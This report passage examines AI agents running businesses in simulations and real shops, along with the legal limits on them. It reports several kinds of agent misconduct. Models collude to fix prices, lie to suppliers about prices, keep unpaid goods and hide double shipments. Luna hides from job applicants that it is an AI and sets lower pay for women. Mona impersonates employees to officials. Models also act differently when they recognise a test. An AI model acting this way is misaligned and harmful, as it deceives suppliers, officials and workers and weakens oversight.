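All four models are small enough for a shopkeeper to run on their own hardware, so the study is weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would perform. The program had the advantage of seeing the stock without asking anyone and always writing in the right language, so Churiwal and colleagues treat its profit as a measure of what a well-run shop could earn, not as the result of a fair contest.

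| Simulation | Starting money | Length | Best average result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500 | 1 year | $16,484 | $63,000 estimated for good play |
| YC-Bench | $200,000 | 1 year | $1.27 million | Nine of 12 models did not consistently end with more than they started with |
| CEO-Bench | $1 million | 500 days | Three models above $1 million, in their best runs | Fixed rules beat every model |
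| MerchantBench | ¥3,000 | 1 year | ¥59,460 | ¥217,610 for people, ¥24,480 for fixed rules |
| E-Commerce Bench | ¥100,000 | 1 year | ¥1,431,425 | Three of 18 models lost money on average |
| KiranaBench | A stocked shop | 30 days | Rs 13,683 profit | Rs 103,434 profit for fixed rules |

The best models in the lower five rows are at least one generation older than the leaders on Vending-Bench 2. GPT-6 Sol made about 50% more from its vending machine than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so the newest models would probably do better in the other simulations too. It is hard to guess how much better, because a model's rank can change a lot between simulations.

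### How agents lose money over a year

Some agents mostly stop working before the simulation ends. In MerchantBench, an agent gets a chance to act every 12 simulated hours. In the simpler harness, Qwen3.7-Max used 68% of these chances in the first quarter of the year and 23% in the last. In another run, an agent using Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover. It then did nothing on 355 of its remaining 523 chances, although it could still have listed new products.

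Other agents keep working but monitor fewer things. As Qwen3.7-Max became less active, checks on suppliers rose from 14% to 34% of its activity. It reacted when a supplier raised a price or ran out of stock, but it rarely looked for new products or investigated why old ones had stopped selling. Ruth would make the same mistake if she spent her days answering emails from the battery supplier and never called a restaurant.

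Delayed feedback also causes losses. A refund can arrive weeks after the agent listed the faulty product, when it has since done hundreds of other things. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left such products in its shop after the refunds came in. The human players removed them and looked for a similar product from another supplier, so they kept the customers.

In E-Commerce Bench, no message tells agents which supplier sent a bad batch, so they have to work it out themselves. Of the agents' 1,141 deals with dishonest suppliers, 943 involved an item that the agent negotiated with the same supplier at least twice. Seventeen of the 18 models made a larger share of their deals with dishonest suppliers late in the year than early on. Sixteen of the 18 models also showed no clear sign of getting better prices when they bought the same item again from the same honest supplier.

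Buying from dishonest suppliers didn't always ruin the business. GPT-5.6 Sol paid them more than 18% of its purchasing budget and still earned the most, while Claude Opus 4.7 paid them almost nothing and finished in the middle. Most of these suppliers delivered a large part of what they promised. The ranking would probably have been different if they had taken the money and delivered nothing.

Some losses come from false beliefs that an agent saves in its memory. In one MerchantBench run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing its weaker products would send more customers to the others. Demand for each product is separate in this simulation, so every removal only lost sales. The agent went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly concluded on day 282 that the simulation would end on day 285. It stopped filling empty places in the shop with 83 days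 still to go, and noticed the mistake only after day 285 had passed and the shop was still open.

A false note does lasting damage because the agent rereads it later and treats it as established fact. In a real company, a colleague might ask why the shelves are empty, but an agent working alone has no one to raise the question. Many agents also hardly use their notes. In E-Commerce Bench, reading and writing notes made up 2.1% of the agents' actions, and one model never wrote any.

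Some of these failures look easy to prevent. Fan and colleagues counted 177 days on which an agent's bank account was overdrawn. On 66 of them, the agent had enough money in its sales platform account to cover the debt and only needed to transfer it. A harness could make that transfer automatically and display the correct end date every morning.

The belief about weaker products is harder to fix with a reminder, because the agent would have had to doubt it and test it, for example by removing five products for two weeks and checking whether the others sold more. Researchers could tell these two kinds of failure apart by adding the obvious reminders and seeing which losses remain.

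### Lying and price-fixing

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of its simulation in which several agents operate machines at the same location and can email each other. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 used the emails to organise a cartel in which the agents agreed on prices, and bottled water went up to $3. Futurism reports that Opus also deliberately sent its rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. When competitors ran short of stock, Opus sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

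Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games, but the agreements didn't always last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

The next Claude model, Opus 5.5, considered price-fixing about thirty times, by Andon Labs' count, and rejected it every time. But it still lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

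In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and said its previous distributor had charged it these lower prices "for months", though it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time or if its written reasoning shows that it made the number up. Under this rule, GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. The model also kept goods it hadn't paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote a rule in its notes to say nothing when a supplier sent the same order twice.

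An agent can do well without lying. GPT-6 Astra never lied in its runs, and it had the highest score on the leaderboard that September. Opus 5.5 lied repeatedly and earned less than Opus 5. But these comparisons can't show how much an agent gained from a lie. If a supplier matches a competitor's price of $1.00 that the agent made up, the agent saves 35 cents on every can, and the simulated suppliers never check with competitors.

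The instructions also give an agent little reason to be honest, since they make the bank balance the only thing that counts. A real company that fixed prices or kept goods it hadn't paid for would risk lawsuits and the loss of its suppliers. A simulation could include those risks by letting suppliers tell each other how an agent has treated them. If agents then stopped lying, the penalty would probably be the reason, but their owners would have a much bigger problem if the lying continued.

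### What the simulations leave out

Agents in these simulations don't have to raise their starting money. In YC-Bench, for example, the agent starts with $200,000 and never has to find an investor, go through due diligence or negotiate a valuation. A high score is therefore evidence only about how well an agent runs a company that already has funding.

The agents don't really choose their business either. The vending machine agent begins with a machine, a location and an employer. In CEO-Bench, the company already sells subscription software, and its product is represented by a single quality score that rises when the agent spends on development. Agents running the online shops have the most freedom because they decide what to sell, but they pick from a catalogue of products people already buy. Ruth, by contrast, had to notice that restaurants were losing food overnight and imagine a sensor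 that didn't exist yet. She also has to discover that its batteries fail in the cold, and the simulated research budgets don't model technical problems like that.

The simulations also leave out company registration, bank checks and contracts that need a human signature. In E-Commerce Bench, for example, opening a new shop takes an agent ¥500 and an hour of simulated time.

Simulated people may be easier to deal with than real ones. Language models play the suppliers in Vending-Bench, and Chen and colleagues warn that such a supplier can reward promises that no real supplier would believe. E-Commerce Bench avoids this by using fixed rules to set every price and a language model only to put the decision into words. Its suppliers are harder to fool, but they can't respond to an offer the rules don't cover, such as a share of future profits.

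Agents can also recognise that they are in a test. According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the research paper on the vending simulation that each product has a reference price and a basic level of sales. It treated supplier closures and customer complaints as possible tricks. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly, paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods, and came 12th with $9,628. Andon Labs thought this caution explained only part of the poor result. Recognising the test could also lead a model to perform better than it would in a real shop, because it remembers the formulas, or to behave more honestly, because it expects somebody to read its emails.

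Researchers could fairly easily add a funding round to one of these simulations. The agent would start with no money, write to simulated investors and run the company on whatever it raised. But a language model would probably have to play the investors, and an agent that can get cheaper soda by making up a price might also raise money by making up a customer. Unless the investors could check the agent's claims, the result wouldn't show much about raising money.

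## What happened when AI agents ran real businesses?

Andon Labs, the company behind the vending machine simulation, has also put AI agents in charge of real businesses. Since 2025 its agents have run a snack shop in an office, a vending machine in a newsroom, a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The office shop eventually made money. The boutique was still losing money in September 2026, as was the café in November.

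Andon Labs and its partners supplied the money and the premises, so none of these agents had to persuade an investor. The agents faced problems that the simulations leave out, such as permits, employees who arrive late, and customers who lie to them for fun.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

In early 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and chatted with customers on Slack, an office messaging service. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shop and also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, so the suppliers were less realistic than the customers.

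Claudius lost money, often by charging too little. When employees began asking for cubes of tungsten, a very heavy metal, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount even though they were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

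Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On 1 April it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

The shop did much better in its second phase, when Claudius ran on newer Claude models and had better tools. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in this phase, even as the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item. Its instructions also required it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Since the models, tools and instructions changed together, it's hard to know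 how much each contributed.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also made arithmetic mistakes, once reporting sales of $2,649.20 towards a $15,000 target and saying $12,287.25 remained, when the correct figure was $12,350.80. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite Cash's management. Both agents used the same underlying model, so Cash tended to share the weaknesses it was supposed to correct.

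The agents still relied on people to handle purchases and catch legal mistakes. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself and had to check with a person before every purchase. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and dropped the idea only when another employee objected.

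### The Wall Street Journal's vending machine

Anthropic's employees grew tired of trying to trick Claudius, so the company handed it to Wall Street Journal reporters, who tested the setups from both phases. Anthropic says the reporters found creative ways to get things for free. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that they manipulated the machine quickly. Saporiti's *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* describes the machine as the failed "socialist" vending machine.

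Most shops would have easier customers than the reporters, who had been invited to break the machine and lost nothing by trying. But an agent that sells to the public can't choose its customers. If one of them finds a message that reliably gets free stock and posts it online, hundreds of others can use it the same day. A human shopkeeper might fall for the trick once and then warn the other staff.

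### How Luna opened Andon Market

In San Francisco, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a much bigger job. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, an expensive neighbourhood, at $7,500 a month. The Observer reports that Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card and told it to run a shop there. The rent alone comes to $270,000 over three years, so Luna would have to pay most of it out of sales.

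Andon Market opened on 1 April 2026. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had designed the brand, chosen the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. The shop sold books, candles, art prints, games and branded merchandise. Luna started with an empty shop and had to decide what to sell, whereas Ruth started with a customer problem.

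According to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*, Luna hired painters through the review site Yelp, gave them instructions over the phone and paid them when they finished. It also hired a contractor to build the furniture and arranged rubbish collection and a security system. Few of these jobs are hard, but opening a shop requires an agent to complete dozens of them in a sensible order, which Luna mostly managed to do.

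Luna advertised online for staff and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) says that Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. When an Andon Labs employee asked why, it answered that telling them would confuse candidates and probably put off good ones.

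The Observer reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. But Pirate Wires interviewed a part-time worker who had been there from the start and was one of three people Luna had hired by August.

Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson says the arrangement has zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). He has also said the company helped with the lease and permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with (SFist). Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. One of its employees served as Luna's main human contact, and a monitoring system alerts the company when Luna breaks its instructions.

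This help solved much of the trust problem, because the landlord had a lease with a company that could pay the rent and the workers had an employer they could sue. An agent without such a backer would have had to persuade the landlord and the workers to rely on it alone. According to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Luna also applied for credit, which seems to be the closest it came to raising capital. The summary doesn't say whether a lender agreed.

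### Candles, book prices and wages

Luna failed to schedule anyone for the shop's opening day, then contacted its new employees and got one to come in at the last minute. NDTV reports that the shop was closed for three days because Luna hadn't arranged staff.

Luna also bought too much. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) publicized the candle orders, and Luna kept ordering more. It bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Candles don't spoil, so a shop can sell them eventually, but until then it can't use the money it spent on them. For example, 300 unsold candles bought at $12 each would tie up $3,600, nearly half a month's rent.

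Some of Luna's prices were strange too. It charged $48 for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a history book that normally sells for $25, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). A high price can still be profitable. If each copy cost Luna $15, it would earn $33 per copy at the higher price and $10 at the normal one, so it would make more money overall unless the higher price drove away about 70% of the buyers. But customers can use their phones to find the same book for about half as much, and many would then wonder about the shop's other prices.

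SUCCESS (2026) reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it had hired. For a full-time worker, that is $4,160 a year. Luna also rewrote the employee handbook after a security camera showed a worker looking at a phone during a quiet hour. etailment, citing the German magazine Der Spiegel, says that Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law unless the workers paid attention to it.

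A human owner might also order too many candles or charge too much for a book, but seems much less likely to forget that a shop needs someone to open the door.

### How Luna dismissed a worker

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier. According to Goryachev, the policy required a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal after more. An employee late that often would be late for the third time at about the fourth shift.

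Luna lost track of the policy and did not apply it. Stan writes that it instead gave progressive warnings and arranged extra training, while Goryachev says that it let every late arrival pass without a warning. etailment mentions 27 late arrivals without a warning, apparently across all the staff. Luna may have sent friendly reminders that only some writers counted as warnings. One morning in July, after Luna had moved to a newer model, a worker said they would be half an hour late but opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as no issue.

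Andon Labs eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for any existing policies, then consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the decision. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) writes that the humans seem to have led Luna to its decision.

Luna didn't do the hard part, which was noticing in April or May that a worker's lateness had become a pattern. By the time somebody asks a manager whether a worker who is usually late is still a good fit, most of the decision has been made. Byrnes's analogy, in which an angel has to keep people's projects on track, seems to fit here, with Andon Labs as the angel.

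Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified. Andon Labs concluded that AI bosses hire quickly but take a long time to fire people.

A harness could prevent part of this by showing Luna the handbook every morning and counting late arrivals automatically, much as the stricter procedures in Project Vend made Claudius check its prices. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance, and a manager also has to handle problems that no rule covers, such as when this employee reportedly left the shop unattended to buy snacks.

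### Did Andon Market make a profit?

In April 2026, reports on the shop's finances contradicted each other. One of the founders said in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) that Luna was now making a profit, and a week later Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) called it "reportedly profitable". But NDTV reported that the shop had lost $13,000 since opening, and Luna estimated that the shop cost about $14,300 a month to run and brought in $6,000 to $8,000.

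The founder may have meant that the shop sold goods for more than it paid for them. A shop can do that and still lose money, because it also has to pay rent and wages.

Later figures leave little doubt about the loss. World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元*, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports a loss of $40,000 by mid-August. In September, etailment reported that sales over roughly five months were about $20,000 and that just over $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left.

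That comes to about $130 a day in sales, while Luna's estimate of its costs works out to $470 a day. The shop would have lost money even if its stock had been free. Sales also seem to have dropped after the first month. If Luna's estimate was right for April, the shop averaged only $3,000 to $3,500 a month after that.

The true loss was probably larger than $40,000. If the money from sales went back into Luna's budget, the shop spent about $60,000 in five months ($40,000 of its starting money plus $20,000 in sales). A rough estimate of three of its costs already comes to much more:

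| Cost over five months | How we get there | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 5 months at $7,500 | $37,500 |
| Wages | One worker for 56 opening hours a week over 22 weeks, at an assumed $20 an hour | $24,640 |
| AI model | etailment's figure | $20,000 |
| Total | | $82,140 |

The opening hours come from Andon Market's website and may have changed over the year. These costs exceed sales by about $62,000, even without stock, furniture or the mural, so Andon Labs probably paid some of the costs separately. It pays Anthropic for the model, and it may also cover the workers' wages, since it guarantees them.

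The AI bill was about as high as the shop's total sales. At $4,000 a month, the AI costs more than a full-time assistant, who would earn about $3,500 at $20 an hour. Luna works around the clock, but a shop that sells about $16 of goods per opening hour doesn't need a manager overnight. A cheaper model might help a lot, as it did in the vending machine simulation.

A person might also have lost money. Many new shops do in their first months, the rent was high, and Andon Labs' founders never expected the shop to be lucrative. This was also only one attempt. A better test would compare it with a shop on the same street run by an ordinary manager with the same $100,000.

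KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April that Luna expected to turn a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. The founders were right, and an investor who had relied on Luna's reasonable-sounding forecast would have lost money.

If the budget keeps falling by about $8,000 a month, the remaining $60,000 will run out in spring 2027, long before the lease ends. The founders hope to keep Luna running for all three years, so they will probably have to put in more money. They want the results of the experiment, so Luna won't need to convince them that the shop is a good investment.

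### Mona's café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026 and put an agent called Mona in charge. Mona originally ran on Google's Gemini model, according to *Meet Mona* (2026), an Associated Press report in Daily Sabah. PC Gamer reports that Mona had a starting budget of just over $21,000.

The agent began well. When Andon Labs sent it the lease, it made a prioritized list of tasks, including registering the food business and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. It advertised for staff, rejected applicants without enough specialty coffee experience and hired two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) says the café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,660, in its first two weeks.

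Running the kitchen was harder. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. To stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's odd purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame" (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves.

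These mistakes were funny and mostly cheap, but the missed deadlines were more serious because a café without bread can't sell sandwiches. Mona missed its main wholesaler's order deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. A barista had to come in on his day off to receive one that arrived at 5 a.m. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

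It also emailed city officials under the names of Andon Labs employees. According to the Observer, it impersonated one of them in an alcohol licence application, on the assumption that officials would prioritise a human. An employee could get into trouble over a false application made in their name, even if they never saw it.

The Associated Press reported in May that the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink, but that less than $5,000 of the budget remained. The $16,000 drop in the budget over a few weeks may overstate the café's losses. If Mona paid the $13,000 deposit from its budget, most of that money could come back when the lease ends. Setting up a café also involves costs that don't recur every month.

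By November, the café's problem was a lack of customers. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many days the bill for the AI model matched or exceeded the day's revenue, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). The café also has to pay rent and the baristas' wages. Mona runs roughly every 30 minutes to check its messages and tasks, or about 48 times a day, regardless of how many coffees the café sells.

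One of Mona's decisions may have driven customers away. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese article, reports that Mona noticed in the summer that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, and stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food. In November the only food on the counter was a long-lasting chocolate ball in plastic wrapping. A barista said people came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left. Andon Labs had meanwhile moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model.

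Some waste is normal in a café. Suppose Mona buys ten pastries for $1.50 each and sells six for $5 each. The café throws away four pastries and still makes $15. If Mona bought none, the café would avoid the waste but lose that $15 and the coffee sales to those six customers.

Mona may have made this mistake because the records showed unsold pastries but not the customers who looked at an empty counter and walked out. The baristas saw these customers every day. A good manager would have asked the baristas why sales were falling, or tried a small order of cinnamon buns for a week to see what happened.

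### How much did people have to help?

The table compares the four businesses using the levels of autonomy from the start of the report. At level 2 the AI acts and a person approves, and at level 3 a person steps in when the AI fails.

| Business | Starting money | Autonomy | Financial result | How people rescued it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Left blank in the published instructions | Level 2 for purchases, level 3 for prices and customers | A loss at first, later mostly profitable weeks | Stopped illegal deals and sorted out disputes with customers |
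| Newsroom machine | Not in Anthropic's account | Similar to Project Vend | Reporters got free stock | Not in Anthropic's account |
| Andon Market | $100,000 | Level 3 for daily decisions, level 2 for the dismissal | About $40,000 lost in five months, probably more | Helped with permits, corrected breaches of employment law, prompted the dismissal |
| Andon Café | Just over $21,000 | Level 3 for daily decisions | No profit by November | Baristas worked around missing and useless deliveries |

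A human owner would also hire people to stock shelves and make coffee, so that work doesn't count as a rescue. The baristas who talked Mona out of cooking the eggs gave a different kind of help. Employees often correct human bosses too, but these agents needed correcting on things that any adult who has used a kitchen would know.

The help also makes it hard to say how the businesses would have done alone. If nobody had stopped the onion contract or the breaches of employment law, Andon Labs might have faced fines or a lawsuit, and a single case could cost more than a small shop earns in a year. Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular intervention. Project Vend's results later improved, but its agents still needed a lot of human support.

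A software business avoids many of these problems because it doesn't have to prepare food or open a shop. But the agent that Bottleneck Labs put in charge of an iPhone app brought in no new revenue either, although the test lasted only 24 hours.

Kindness to customers and staff explains part of the losses. Claudius gave customers discounts, and Luna told a late employee not to worry. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them act like a friend who wants to be nice. Petersson points out that more ruthless models have made more money in tests, but he worries about what they would be like as bosses. Luna could have enforced its own attendance policy without being ruthless, though an owner might be tempted to choose a more ruthless model.

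### How many customers came because of the AI?

The shop and the café both drew publicity, but nobody seems to have published a count of customers who came to see an AI at work. Andon Market's website advertises that the shop was on the front page of the New York Times, and Business Today wrote in April that the café was becoming a tourist attraction. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found that the shop looked like any other boutique with mediocre home decor, so its stock is unlikely to explain the attention.

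The café's early sales included two deals that an ordinary new café would struggle to get. One customer paid $952 in advance for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Together these make up about 27% of the revenue from the first two weeks, if that total includes both. Part of the café's early income was therefore payment for coffees it still had to serve.

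The drop in sales since then also suggests that novelty drove some of the early sales. The café took in about $330 a day in its first two weeks. In November it had fewer than ten purchases a day. If a typical purchase was worth $10, it took in less than $100 a day, a fall of at least 70%. The café had also stopped selling fresh food, so lost novelty doesn't explain the whole fall. Luna's sales seem to have fallen by about half after April, but that estimate relies on Luna's own figures for the first month.

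Novelty had the opposite effect in Anthropic's office. The employees were the customers, and many enjoyed talking Claudius into discounts. Anthropic says it helped when they grew tired of doing so. Publicity can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it is, depending on whether it attracts people who want to buy something or people who want to see what they can talk the agent into.

Andon Labs benefits more from the publicity than its shops do. Barmann calls Andon Market a marketing tool for the startup, and even mistakes such as having too many candles are useful because they attract more attention than getting the order right. A loss of $62,000 might be worthwhile if the coverage brings Andon Labs one large client. The next owner of an AI-run boutique will pay the same rent but get far less press coverage.

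Andon Labs could measure the effect fairly easily. Customers at Andon Market pick up a phone and tell Luna what they want to buy, so Luna could ask each one how they heard about the shop. It could then report its sales to local shoppers separately from its sales to people who came to talk to an AI.

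## Which steps does the law reserve for a person?

An AI agent can prepare almost every document a new company needs and can file or send many of them itself, but a few roles still need a person. In the United States, a corporation's directors must be people, a bank has to record who controls the company, and the IRS asks for an individual's name before it issues a tax number.

If Ruth's agent breaks a promise to a restaurant, the restaurant also needs someone to sue. It can't sue the agent, because only a legal person can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. In the US, the UK and the EU, humans and companies are legal persons, but AI agents are not.

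### How an agent can commit a company

An AI agent's actions can still bind the company that uses it. Suppose Ruth's company gives an agent an email account, a bank card and permission to order parts, and the agent orders 2,500 batteries. The company has bought them, just as it would have if a stock-control program had placed the order.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no individual knew about the terms. A federal law on electronic signatures also requires the software's action to be legally attributable to whoever it binds. Ruth's company could therefore dispute an order from an agent that a thief had set up in its name, but it couldn't dispute one from its own agent just because nobody had read it.

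A company can also be liable for what its software tells people. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### From registration to the tax return

The table gives the usual position in the US. Details differ between states.

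| Legal act | Can software prepare it? | Can software carry it out? | Who is liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a company | Yes | Yes, on behalf of a person or company | Whoever signs, for false statements |
| Serve as a director | It can write the board papers | No | The directors, for breaking their duties |
| Open a bank account | Yes | It can apply, but the bank must identify a person | The company, and anyone who lies to the bank |
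| Sign contracts | Yes | Yes, with the company's authority | The company |
| Employ staff | Yes | Mostly, but a person checks identity documents | The employer |
| Sell shares | Yes | It can send the documents once the directors approve | The company, and sometimes its managers |
| Pay tax | Yes | It can file and pay, but an officer signs a corporation's return | The company, and sometimes its managers |

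Registration comes first because the company doesn't exist until the state accepts its founding document, as Stripe's *What legal documents do startups need in the US?* explains. Delaware allows a person, a partnership or another company to found a corporation. An AI agent is none of these, but it can fill in the form and submit it for Ruth. In the UK, new directors have had to verify their identity since November 2025.

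Under Delaware's corporation law, every director must be a "natural person", meaning a human. The UK requires at least one human director, and Germany requires every managing director of its standard private company, the GmbH, to be human. But an American limited liability company (LLC) doesn't need a board, and its owners, called members, can appoint another company to manage it.

Banks check the identities of their customers and of the people behind them. Stripe's *Know Your Business (KYB)* describes how these checks work for companies. Under US Treasury rules, a bank generally has to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person with significant responsibility for running it. If five friends each own 20%, none of them reaches the ownership threshold, but the bank still needs the name of someone in charge.

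An agent can advertise a job, interview applicants and send an offer, as Luna did for Andon Market. But a person acting for a US employer has to examine each new worker's identity documents and sign a form under penalty of perjury. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, so an agent that dismissed a barista without human review could break the law.

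The company owes the tax, but its managers can sometimes owe it too. Suppose Ruth's agent withholds $12,000 in tax from her employees' wages and then spends the money on batteries. If Ruth knew and let it happen, the IRS can collect the $12,000 from her personally.

### Where Naïve still needs its users

Naïve, a startup in Palo Alto, sells a service that agents can use to set up and run companies. In an August 2026 press release, Naïve said its tools let agents "operate as distinct legal and economic entities". The company's own instructions show that people still have to take part:

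1. The agent submits the name, email address and percentage of each owner. The percentages must add up to 100, and exactly one owner must be the person responsible for dealing with the tax office.
2. Each owner opens a link in a browser, scans an identity document, takes a selfie and enters an address and Social Security number.
3. The service compares the owners' names with sanctions lists.
4. Once every owner has passed, the agent can request the company. If a check is incomplete, the agent gets an error message.
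5. A partner firm, doola, files the papers with the state and applies for the tax number.

Suppose Ruth owns 60% of the new company and a friend owns 40%. If the friend ignores the emailed link, the agent can send another, but it can't take the selfie for him. Naïve's software won't mark the company as ready until he passes.

doola (2026) calls this its first partnership in which an agent forms the company instead of the founder. That is true of the paperwork. But on another page, Naïve describes the person who passed the identity check as the legally recognised principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts.

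Naïve also lets users set budgets and require a person's approval for sensitive actions. Ruth had to take the selfie, but these limits are optional, so she could let the agent spend freely once the company existed.

### Rules for selling shares

In the US, a company must register a sale of shares with the SEC unless the sale qualifies for an exemption. Registration requires a long public document and costs far too much for a company like Ruth's, so startups nearly always use an exemption.

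A common exemption, Rule 506(b), lets Ruth raise any amount from "accredited" investors. For individuals, this usually means an income above $200,000 or more than $1 million in wealth, not counting their home. She can also include up to 35 others who understand the risks. She must file a brief notice with the SEC within 15 days of the first sale, and she can't advertise the shares.

An agent could easily break the advertising rule by emailing 5,000 strangers about the investment, which regulators will probably count as advertising. Unless another exemption applies, the investors can then demand their money back. Rule 506(c) allows advertising, but every buyer must be accredited and the company must take reasonable steps to check. Somebody therefore has to choose between the two rules before the agent sends its first email.

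The rules differ elsewhere. In the UK, an unauthorised business generally can't invite people to invest unless an authorised firm has approved the message, although there are exemptions for some wealthy or experienced investors. In the EU, a public share offer normally requires a detailed document called a prospectus, but an offer made only to professional investors doesn't.

US law also requires anyone in the business of carrying out share transactions for others to register as a broker. Ruth's company isn't a broker when it sells its own shares, and a software firm that charges her a flat $200 a month for an agent probably isn't one either. But a firm that runs agents for hundreds of startups might take 5% of whatever they raise. It would earn $50,000 from a $1 million round, and only if the deal closed. Regulators treat that kind of payment as a strong sign that a firm is a broker. If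 the firm should have registered and didn't, Ruth may be able to cancel her contract with it.

### When an agent overstates revenue

An exemption from registration doesn't allow a company to mislead investors. Suppose Ruth has 1,000 sensors in restaurants, but 400 of them are on free trials. Her agent counts all 1,000 at $15 a month and tells an investor that the company has $180,000 in annual revenue. They agree to value the company at 20 times that amount before the investment, and the investor pays $1 million.

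| | What the agent said | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Paying sensors | 1,000 | 600 |
| Annual revenue | $180,000 | $108,000 |
| Pre-money valuation | $3.6 million | $2.16 million |
| Investor's share for $1 million | 21.7% | 31.6% |

At the true valuation, a 21.7% share is worth about $687,000, so the investor has overpaid by about $313,000.

The agent spoke for the company, so the investor would sue the company first. The main federal rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, bans false statements about important facts in a share sale. But the investor has to show that whoever made the statement knew it was false or was reckless about it. If Ruth read the agent's message, noticed the mistake and took the money anyway, she could be personally liable as well.

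The case is harder if nobody read the message, because courts usually look at what people at the company knew. The investor would have other options. Investment contracts usually include a promise that the company's financial figures are accurate, which the company can break without meaning to. Many state laws also let buyers recover their money unless the seller can show that it couldn't reasonably have known about the error. The SEC can bring some cases for carelessness alone.

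An agent that answers questions from more than 130 investors, as Lyzr's reportedly did, could give them all the same wrong figure. Ruth would be much safer if she checked how the agent calculates revenue before it talks to anyone.

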